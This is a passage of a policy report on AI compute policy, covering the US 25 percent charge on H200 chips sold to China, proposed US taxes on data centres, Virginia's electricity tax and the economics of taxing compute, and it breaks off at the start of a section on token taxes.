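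Public buyers could also give European providers the steady demand they need to grow. An individual hospital has little reason to pay more for a European cloud, because most of the benefit of a stronger industry goes to others. A common rule for all public buyers would address this problem, although it might also protect providers that offer a worse service.

Critics, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, expect the rules to divide the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The Commission argues that they would unify it by replacing differing national rules with a single EU framework. The criteria would indeed be the same everywhere, but governments would choose which level to require, so hospital records might need level 2 in one country and level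 4 in another unless the Commission stepped in.

The extra cost is hard to estimate before anyone knows which activities need which level. Levels 3 and 4 would probably be expensive, because providers would need staff with EU citizenship and would spread audit costs over fewer customers. European companies, which together have 15 percent of the market, might also struggle to take on many large public bodies within 12 months.

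Stricter requirements can also mean using a weaker AI model. The developers of the leading American models control the weights and every update, so a defence ministry at level 4 would probably have to use a European or openly available model. It might accept a weaker model for military planning, where a leak or a sudden shutdown could be disastrous. A city office that wants help answering letters faces much less risk from either, and would lose more by waiting for a sovereign service.

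## The 25 percent charge on AI chips sold to China

Since January 2026 the United States has charged 25 percent of the value of certain AI chips that pass through the country on their way to China. The charge is legally an import tariff, but it is the closest existing measure to a tax on moving compute across a border. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips under the arrangement in one quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them.

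### From 15 percent to 25 percent

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable chip from AMD. In August it agreed to license both if the companies paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. President Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to *Trump's unprecedented, potentially unconstitutional deal with Nvidia and AMD, explained* (Lichtenberg, 2025). The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, called the deal in effect an export tax, a term neither the companies nor the administration used. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" that could spread to other industries.

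In December 2025 Trump extended the idea to a much better chip, the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China, subject to a 25 percent charge. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, with faster memory, and is more than six times as fast as the H20. Trump said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel.

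### The licence conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the licensing half of the deal into effect on January 15, 2026. For users in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies at about 15,800 TPP, but its B200, at about 39,600, does not.

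The rule caps exports of each model to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP and counts from the model's first commercial shipment in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for American use, it could send 500,000 to China. But Nvidia had shifted most of its production to newer chips, so by 2026 American purchases of the H200 were probably adding little to the cap.

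Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for their advanced chips, including newer models. They must show that the Chinese order will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Dong (2026) points out in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that this is hard to show, because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the same processes and has little spare capacity.

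Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications, though it may test only a sample. The buyer must have procedures to keep military users, intelligence agencies, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies from using the chips, including over a network. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission to share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the application.

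BIS therefore asked about remote users inside China ten months before it imposed its worldwide control on rental. It has much less chance of checking the answers there because Chinese authorities control the buildings where the chips are.

The relaxation does not cover Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. ByteDance could apply to install H200s in Beijing with some chance of approval, but an application to own the same chips in Johor would still face a presumption of denial.

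### Why the chips pass through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS rules make it necessary to route chips bound for China through the United States. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the required tests must take place there. Chips sent directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

The tariff applies when the chips enter the United States. Trump imposed it through a proclamation published in the Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which took effect on the same day as the BIS rule. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products,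 industry and public bodies, and lets the Commerce Secretary add further exemptions. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the measure as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

The importer of an H200 with a declared value of $30,000 would pay $7,500. The laboratory would then test the batch, and the chip would leave for China. Companies that re-export goods can normally reclaim most of the import duty through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation forbids it for these chips. Nvidia also could not easily avoid the duty by testing the chips in a foreign trade zone, where companies can store and re-export goods duty-free, because BIS requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States. These zones are outside that territory for duty purposes.

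### The constitutional and statutory objections

The US Constitution bans any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The 15 percent arrangement was clearly vulnerable under the second ban, because the companies were paying for licences. It was easier to defend under the first, because the H20s went from Taiwan to China without entering an American state, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether the constitutional ban covers such goods.

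Because the chips now pass through the United States, the government collects the money as a customs duty under a different statute and can argue that it is neither a licence fee nor a tax on exports. But the route also means that the chips are exported from American soil, which makes the constitutional objection easier to raise.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how a court might approach the charge. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened the process of exporting. It has allowed general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, such as a tax on corporate income. The 25 percent tariff would look more like a general tax if it also fell on many chips that stay in the United States, but the exemptions may cover all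 such chips. The government could call the charge a fee for a service, which the Constitution permits, but such a fee has to roughly match the service, and this one rises with the value of the chips.

Section 232 raises a further difficulty. The Commerce Secretary found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, and a charge on chips that stop briefly for testing does little to change that. Defenders can reply that companies could avoid the tariff by making their chips in America, and that courts have usually given presidents some latitude under this law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president's emergency economic powers do not authorise tariffs, and contrasted them with Section 232, which does.

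Critics seem to have the better argument on substance. The chips would not enter the United States if BIS did not require it, and Trump announced the 25 percent as a share of sales to China before anyone had written the tariff. Dong also quotes him saying that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value". A court that looked mainly at the legal form might still uphold the charge, since customs officers collect it on imports.

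No court appears to have ruled on either charge. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company for its records in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the law forbids payments for licences, but they did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. Nvidia has little reason to sue the government, which could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences.

Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chip makers, cloud companies that lose Chinese tenants, and American customers who wait longer for chips. California might have a claim too, if the charge reduces Nvidia's taxable profit. These plaintiffs would need to show that the payment caused their loss, which is harder now that Nvidia has stopped shipping.

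In a letter, members of the U.S. House of Representatives called the charge "likely illegal" and noted that Trump approved the sales hours after the Justice Department had stressed the need to keep such chips from China. In November 2026, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

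### Licences, deliveries and a stockpile in Hong Kong

China was the first obstacle to sales. In January 2026, its customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and the government told technology companies to stop ordering them, according to *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A US official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

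By May, Washington had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In mid-July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

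China then let in a limited number of the chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most of the licensed chips had to remain in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites two people who said about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

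On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Sales had come to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The table assumes a price of $30,000 per chip and a tariff on the full price.

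| Quantity | H200 chips | Value | Tariff at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that the US licences would allow, if all ten buyers had 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $30 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | $18 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Most that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve | 200,000 | $6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 25 | 80,000 | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

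Nvidia's sales fit the reports that several companies have about 10,000 chips each, but they are far too small to include the stockpile. Kessler's testimony rules out most of it having arrived before mid-July. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stockpiled chips as sold, some may have come through other channels, or the two sources may have overstated the number. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the export cap would also permit a stockpile of that size only if Nvidia had sold at least 1.2 million H200s for American use.

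The US government does not appear to have published how much it has collected. Based on Nvidia's reported sales, a reasonable estimate for the quarter is about $600 million. The total would be lower if the importer declared a value below the final sale price, and several times higher if the whole stockpile had passed through US customs.

### The charge as a price and as revenue

A tax normally discourages buyers by raising the price, but that effect was probably weak here because buyers were limited much more by permission than by money. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, or roughly $115,000 per chip, about three times the price a year earlier. A buyer willing to pay that much would not give up a licensed chip over an extra $7,500.

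The charge may instead have reduced Nvidia's profit. Nvidia warned that it might be unable to pass on "all or any" of the earlier 15 percent, and Dong presumes the same applies to the 25 percent. Unofficial prices suggest Chinese buyers could have afforded the whole amount. But Nvidia was competing with Huawei for long-term customers, which gave it a reason to charge less than buyers were willing to pay.

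The charge is a small and unreliable source of revenue. Even if it brought in $600 million every quarter, the annual total would be $2.4 billion, less than 0.01 percent of America's $37 trillion national debt. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no licensed Hopper sales to China, so the government should expect little or nothing from them. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price, or nearly 15 times the licensed Hopper sales. That card complies with the export limits without this kind of licence, so it presumably does not have to pass through the United States or incur the tariff.

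The charge was most useful politically. It let Trump present the reversal of an export ban as a payment to the country, and it gave supporters of the sales a benefit to point to. The security case for the charge is much weaker, because a model trained on a taxed H200 is just as useful to China's armed forces as one trained on an untaxed H200. Only the licence conditions address that risk. The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which is a good reason for the statute's ban on licence fees, even if $600 million is too little to have driven the policy.

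Beijing's response limited what either side could gain from the deal. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks China would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia chips. Officials reportedly let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to favor Chinese chips for inference. This split makes sense for China because its chips are further behind in training than in inference, and inference gives their makers a large market.

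### Owning chips in China or renting them abroad

The tariff made owning chips in China somewhat less attractive than renting them abroad, because it does not apply to chips that go straight from Taiwan to a Malaysian data centre. At a rent of $2 an hour, a $30,000 chip costs as much as about 1.7 years of continuous use, and the $7,500 tariff raises that to 2.1 years. An owner also pays for the server, the building and the electricity, but may be able to use the chip for several more years.

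Renting had other advantages that mattered more. A Chinese company could rent Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100e each, whereas the best Nvidia chip it could get under license for use in China counts as one. Renting also didn't require Beijing's permission to import hardware. Dong expected the January rule to draw some Chinese customers away from foreign cloud providers, but Beijing's import limits left most of them few H200s to switch to.

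The November rule on remote access then restricted the alternative. For a Chinese company that wants the use of 1,000 H200s, enough to exceed that rule's threshold, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Arrangement | US licensing policy | 25 percent charge | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own them in China | Case by case | Yes | Beijing's import limits; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
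| Own them in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | No, if shipped directly | Nvidia has halted server shipments |
| Rent newly shipped ones in Malaysia | Case by case | No, if shipped directly | Nvidia has halted server shipments |

The tariff encouraged renting, which is the safer choice for American security because rented chips stay outside China. But the January rule opened a legal route to owning the chips in China, and the November rule made renting harder. If Beijing relaxed its import limits and Nvidia resumed sales, a large Chinese developer might find it easier to get American permission to own H200s in China than to rent them in Johor.

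The charge could change before that happens. The proclamation outlines a second phase with broader tariffs on semiconductors and relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said a broad tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). A tariff that also applied to chips for American use would look less like a tax on exports to China, and the government could defend it more easily in court.

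## Taxing data centres where they stand: the US proposals

The 25 percent tariff falls on chips that pass through the United States to China. In 2026 American politicians also began to propose taxes on the much larger number that stay in the country. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from a fee on data centres' water to a tax on layoffs. One of the most detailed plans in Congress is the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper from August 2026. The staff would end three federal tax benefits for new data centres and charge the operators a percentage of their income.

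### Three lost benefits and a new tax

The staff argue that data centres no longer need tax breaks. Construction had quadrupled in four years, and hyperscalers were on course to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026.

Bonus depreciation is probably the most important of the three benefits. It lets a company deduct the full price of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. Without it, the company would deduct the same total over several years, so the benefit is getting the tax saving sooner. On a $100 server, an immediate deduction saves $21 at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, and discounted future savings at 8 percent a year, the saving would be worth about $18. Losing bonus depreciation would be like paying about 3 percent more for the server.

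New data centres would also lose access to money from opportunity zone funds, which get tax relief for investing in poor areas. The staff say data centres bring those areas few lasting jobs. Finally, rent from new data centres would no longer qualify for the favourable tax treatment of real estate investment trusts, which are property companies that pay little corporate tax if they pass most of their income to shareholders.

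The new tax would apply to operators' gross receipts, meaning everything their customers pay, before costs. The staff propose "a low single-digit rate". An operator would owe the tax even in years when it lost money. This matters because, as Ramzanali notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The burden would depend heavily on an operator's profit margin. A 3 percent tax would take 15 percent of the profit of an operator that keeps 20 cents of each dollar, and 60 percent if it keeps only 5 cents, unless it could raise its prices.

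The staff define the operator as the company that runs a data centre and can sell its services, whether or not it owns the building. They would exempt internet infrastructure, companies' small in-house IT departments, and small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers.

Equipment from before 2024 would reduce the tax for all but the largest companies. In the staff's example, a data centre has $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025. The older equipment is 20 percent of the total, so the tax falls by that share. The reduction would do little for AI data centres, because companies installed most of their AI chips after 2023. It would mainly help older sites that store files and run websites.

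### Minimum receipts for the largest companies

A tax on receipts from renting out compute would miss the compute that companies use themselves. Google, for example, answers its users' questions with its own chips in its own data centres, so there are no rental receipts to tax. A company could also reduce its tax by renting compute to a firm it partly owns at an artificially low price.

The staff's solution is to use a data centre's costs to calculate minimum receipts. This minimum would include part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's spending on items such as electricity and wages, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on the minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

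The white paper leaves the percentages open, so these figures are invented. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion and the rules count a fifth of that, or $2 billion, each year. Adding $500 million of running costs and then a 20 percent margin brings the total to $3 billion. If outside customers paid only $1 billion because the owner used the rest of the compute itself, a 3 percent tax on the $3 billion total would come to $90 million, compared with $30 million if it applied only to customer payments.

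The minimum would apply to data centres that very large operators own, lease or run, and the staff suggest that this group include any company with more than $25 billion of data centre assets. It would also apply where a single customer uses more than half of a data centre and spends at least $2 billion a year on data centre services. OpenAI and Anthropic, which spent $16.3 billion and $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, would both meet that spending threshold. A company could not avoid the minimum by financing or guaranteeing a data centre that it does not formally own.

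The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff have no rule yet for data centres abroad that serve American customers. They think the American lead in data centres and "non-tax barriers" might keep companies from leaving, and they want to consider the matter further. They do say, however, that services provided to American customers from data centres in space would be taxable.

### The draft bill and the new Congress

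Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the promised draft bill on October 23, 2026 (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The draft keeps the tax on operators and adds research and development credits to the benefits that data centres would lose. On the same day, Wyden and three other Democratic senators released a separate bill to extend unemployment insurance and support workers who retrain after losing jobs to AI. Wyden has said that helping such workers should be a priority for the new revenue.

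Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which puts Wyden in line to chair the committee. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so they have an easier route than most laws. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The bill appears to have no public timetable.

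Democrats have not settled on this tax either. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI in August. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* describes a House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The campaign group Public Citizen wants both kinds of tax, and its *Response to Senator Wyden's data center tax proposal* (2026) suggests adjusting an energy tax each year for operators that bring down household electricity rates. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before lawmakers had decided what a tax should achieve. The criticism is fair, because a tax that raises money well may do little to slow automation or protect a town's water supply.

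### Taxing compute or taxing what it produces

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish between taxing the stock of compute and taxing its output. A tax on the stock charges a company for owning chips or data centres, while a tax on output charges for the answers, images and other services the chips produce. They advise against taxing the stock for now, but accept taxing output when the buyer is a consumer, which leads to taxes at the point of use.

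Their main reason is a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that a government should avoid taxing the things businesses use to make other things. Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of molecules with $100 of rented compute or $102 of laboratory work. It chooses compute, but a 3 percent tax would raise that price to $103, and the company would switch to the laboratory. The government would collect nothing, and the economy would use an extra $2 of labour and materials to get the same result. A tax on the finished medicine would raise money without giving the company a reason to choose the more expensive method.

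The Senate staff's tax would fall on the wrong side of this line because most customers of data centres are businesses, so a tax on the receipts is largely a tax on an input. For the biggest companies, whose minimum receipts depend partly on what their equipment cost, it would come close to a tax on their stock of equipment.

However, the Diamond-Mirrlees result depends on the government being able to tax consumption as much as it needs to. The United States has no national value-added tax, and Korinek and Lockwood themselves regard taxes on capital such as compute as a secondary option where consumption taxes are limited. Supporters of a compute tax can reasonably argue that the better tax, on consumption, is not available.

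Economists also make an exception for rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile. Taxing a monopolist's excess profit need not discourage investment. But a receipts tax is a crude way to tax rents, because it takes the same percentage from a hyperscaler with plenty of chips as from a neocloud that barely covers its loan payments.

The advice would change if AI systems came to run companies themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned. Governments would then have few wages or consumer purchases to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing forest, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simple model, the best yearly tax on such systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent.

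Other models reach different answers because they assume AI replaces different workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) divides workers into cognitive and manual. In its model, AI at first raises manual wages relative to cognitive ones. This narrows the wage gap and makes redistribution easier, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax other capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a later stage, in which cognitive workers have fallen behind and a tax on AI may become the better policy. It also warns against treating compute and AI software as the same thing. A tax on data centres falls on the hardware, regardless of how the software affects wages.

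### Revenue, automation and local costs

Supporters expect a compute tax to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI reduces wages. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports a worst-case scenario from the non-profit Windfall Trust in which developed countries lose 15 percent of their tax revenue.

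A 3 percent receipts tax would replace little of the revenue from payroll taxes. If the United States had 72 percent of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, and each earned $2 an hour, receipts would be about $200 billion a year and the tax would raise about $6 billion. The real figure could be higher, because companies have installed many more chips since then and the tax would also cover ordinary data centres. Six billion dollars could fund a retraining programme, but the government expects to collect about 300 times as much, $1.8 trillion, in payroll taxes in 2026.

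Ending tax benefits might matter more than the new tax. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Only part of this relates to data centres, but a fifth of it would still be two and a half times the new tax's estimated yield.

Some supporters care more about slowing automation than about raising revenue. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that when governments find it costly to compensate workers afterwards, they should discourage technologies that replace labour and encourage those that make workers more productive. A data centre tax falls on both, because the same chips can replace a translator or help a doctor. A rate of 3 percent is also too low to have much effect.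 Companies kept buying when rental prices for chips rose by around 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

The third purpose is to make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours. Faivre and Cen report that a utility in Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Economists call such costs externalities and often recommend a tax equal to the damage. The Senate staff's tax, however, would charge the same rate to a site that strains its local grid as to one beside an underused power station. Ohio's regulators target these costs better by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the electrical capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Harder (2026) reports in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* that members of Congress were considering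 broadly similar power charges in October.

### Objections to a compute tax

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, appeared two months before the white paper, so it deals with compute taxes in general. Albrecht starts from Diamond and Mirrlees and adds that a tax on an input spreads through every product that depends on it, from weather forecasts to fraud detection. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would pay such a tax indirectly, but the argument is standard economics and critics with no such link also make it.

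Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying. If investors can easily put their money elsewhere, they will build fewer data centres until the after-tax return recovers, and workers with less equipment will earn lower wages. This argument is more convincing for the long run. For the next few years compute is scarce, and operators already charge as much as customers will pay, so they would probably absorb much of a small tax.

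Albrecht doubts that legislators could define taxable compute, since phones and games consoles also compute. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff avoid most of this difficulty by proposing to tax data centres instead of calculations. Their tax would therefore fall on streaming films and storing hospital records as well as on AI.

In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, the technology policy group ITIF disputes that the tax base is in danger. It calculates that labour's share of national income, about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before total tax revenue declined. The share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. It may fall faster than it has in the past if AI can do most office work, and revenue can fall short of what is needed without declining, for instance if unemployment rises faster than tax receipts. Still,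 the calculation is a good reason not to design a permanent tax on the assumption that the tax base will collapse, since no collapse has started.

Property companies object to losing the existing benefits. Roundtable Weekly, a real estate industry newsletter, calls the changes "discriminatory tax penalties" because bonus depreciation and the other rules apply to many kinds of investment. The rules do apply that widely, so a company choosing between a data centre and a factory would have a new reason to prefer the factory. But the present system isn't neutral either. Korinek and Lockwood note that a company can face a negative tax rate on equipment if it borrows to buy it, deducts the interest and also deducts the equipment's cost early. Removing bonus depreciation from all equipment would answer the industry's complaint about discrimination, but the industry would be unlikely to support it.

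### How heavy a 3 percent tax would be

Albrecht and ITIF both predict leakage, but neither measures how much would move. Albrecht expects training runs to move to Canada or the Gulf, and ITIF names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as growing rivals.

A comparison with electricity gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million a year to run, including the cost of the chips, and electricity is a tenth of that. If customers pay just enough to cover the costs, a 3 percent tax on receipts comes to $3 million, and

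$3 million ÷ $10 million = 30 percent.

The tax would therefore cost the operator as much as a 30 percent rise in the price of power. Companies consider a difference of that size when they choose a site.

The equivalent rise in the power price is larger for the newest chips, because electricity is a smaller part of their cost. A Blackwell that rents for $5 an hour and needs 2 kilowatts uses 20 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax would be 15 cents, equal to a 75 percent rise in the power price. Such comparisons can alarm people too much, because electricity is only 4 percent of the rent and the tax would add only 3 percent to the total. As in Europe, a long wait for a grid connection can cost more.

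### State exemptions and Virginia's electricity tax

American states have competed for data centres with tax breaks for years, so their experience is the nearest thing to evidence. According to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, around 38 to 40 states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. With so many states offering the exemption, it gives none of them much advantage, but a state that ended it might worry about being one of the few without it.

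Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world and has exempted their equipment since 2010. In the 2025 fiscal year operators saved about $1.94 billion on $33.2 billion of equipment, a discount of 5.8 percent (Uptime Institute, 2026). The state legislature's auditors found that Virginia got back only 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar it gave up (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). Local governments do much better. Loudoun County, in the north of the state, expects $1.3 billion in tax from data centres this year (Sowers, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, 2026). The exemption can therefore benefit a county greatly even when the state loses money on it.

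Virginia's Senate voted in 2026 to end data centres' tax exemption early. Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed this, reportedly because breaking a promise that runs to 2035 could damage the state's reputation with investors (Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*). In June the legislature compromised by keeping the exemption and adding a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity. The tax runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2028 (Wingfield 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). It also applies to electricity that operators generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by installing gas turbines.

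The state may keep no more than $600 million a year and must return any excess to the operators in proportion to what they paid. Uptime Institute calculates that collections would reach this limit at an average load of 6.23 gigawatts. Above that load, the effective rate falls as consumption grows. If data centres averaged 8 gigawatts, they would pay about $770 million and get $170 million back, for an effective rate of less than 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

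The table applies these measures to a 100 MW site in Virginia with 50,000 Blackwells. If the site rented them all out at $2 an hour per H100e, it would take in about $2.2 billion a year. The figures for the electricity taxes are based on the site running at 90 percent of its maximum load. The figure for the exemption is based on servers that cost as much as those in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster and last five years.

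| Measure | Effect on the site each year | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal receipts tax at 3 percent | Costs $66 million | 3.0% |
| Virginia's electricity tax | Costs $8.7 million, before any refund | 0.4% |
| Salinas's federal electricity tax | Costs $7.9 million | 0.4% |
| Virginia's sales tax exemption | Saves $41 million | 1.9% |

Virginia's tax takes back only about a fifth of what its exemption gives this site. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that the statewide exemption is worth roughly three times the most the tax can raise, and industry lobbyists had essentially asked for this deal. If data centres stay in Virginia, that will show only that they accept a smaller subsidy.

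Nobody appears to have measured any relocation yet. The first payment was due in September 2026, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), and a company would need years to build a replacement elsewhere. TaxProf Blog reports one large withdrawal, which had other causes. A company owned by the investment firm Blackstone gave up its part of a 2,100-acre campus in Prince William County after residents organised against it and the rezoning turned out to have a procedural defect.

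Washington State may provide a cleaner test. It has already ended its exemption for replacement servers, and its governor wants to end the remaining exemption, for new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson. Even a clear result there would be weak evidence of how a federal tax would work, because an operator can leave Washington for Oregon and keep the same laws, currency and customers, but would have to leave the country to escape a federal tax.

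### Where the computing could go

Training could move abroad more easily than inference because developers can run it remotely, as Chinese companies reportedly did in Southeast Asia. The United States dropped its export control on model weights in November 2026, and the Senate staff's plan would not tax an American company for bringing home a model trained abroad. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so the movable part of the business is large.

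Inference depends more than training on being near its customers. Hospitals, banks and public offices often have to keep their data in the country, and some services need very fast replies. Providers also have to keep inference running at all hours, whereas training can stop and resume from a saved copy. This makes distant sites with unreliable power or a risk of war less attractive for inference.

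Export licences limit where companies can move their chips, but they restrict American companies much less than foreign ones. American hyperscalers can generally send chips to Canada or Mexico without a licence, and the largest have conditional exemptions for Malaysia, Brazil and the UAE. The companies that would pay most of the tax could therefore move their chips abroad most easily. The government could withdraw these exemptions, but it would then be using a security law to protect its tax revenue.

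A shortage of suitable sites is probably a stronger barrier for the next few years. The first buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus have power for about 250,000 H100e, roughly 2 percent of the computing capacity running in the United States at the end of 2025. Canada has cheap hydroelectricity and no war nearby, but a gigawatt of new supply takes years to arrange there too. Chips already in American data centres are unlikely to move, since the owner would lose income during the transfer and still need a building for them.

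A 3 percent tax would therefore matter most for training sites that companies have not yet started, particularly if another government offers a tax break, as India does for foreign cloud companies. Some of those sites would probably go abroad, but the tax alone seems too small to end the American lead. A 10 percent tax would pose a greater risk to that lead, because it would cost the 100 MW site about $220 million a year.

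Congress could reduce the incentive to leave by taxing the services that foreign data centres provide to American customers, as the staff propose to do for data centres in space. That would work reasonably well for rented compute and for inference. It would miss a company that trains its own model in its own data centre in Canada, because no customer pays for the training. To tax that company, the United States would have to calculate minimum receipts for a data centre outside its territory, and Canada might well tax the same data centre.

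## Taxing AI where it is used: token taxes

A company can avoid a tax on data centres by building its next data centre abroad. Supporters of a token tax want to remove that incentive by taxing the sale of an AI service in the customer's country, wherever the chips are. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model processes and generates. Developers already count them because many business customers pay by the token.

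### A surcharge at the point of sale

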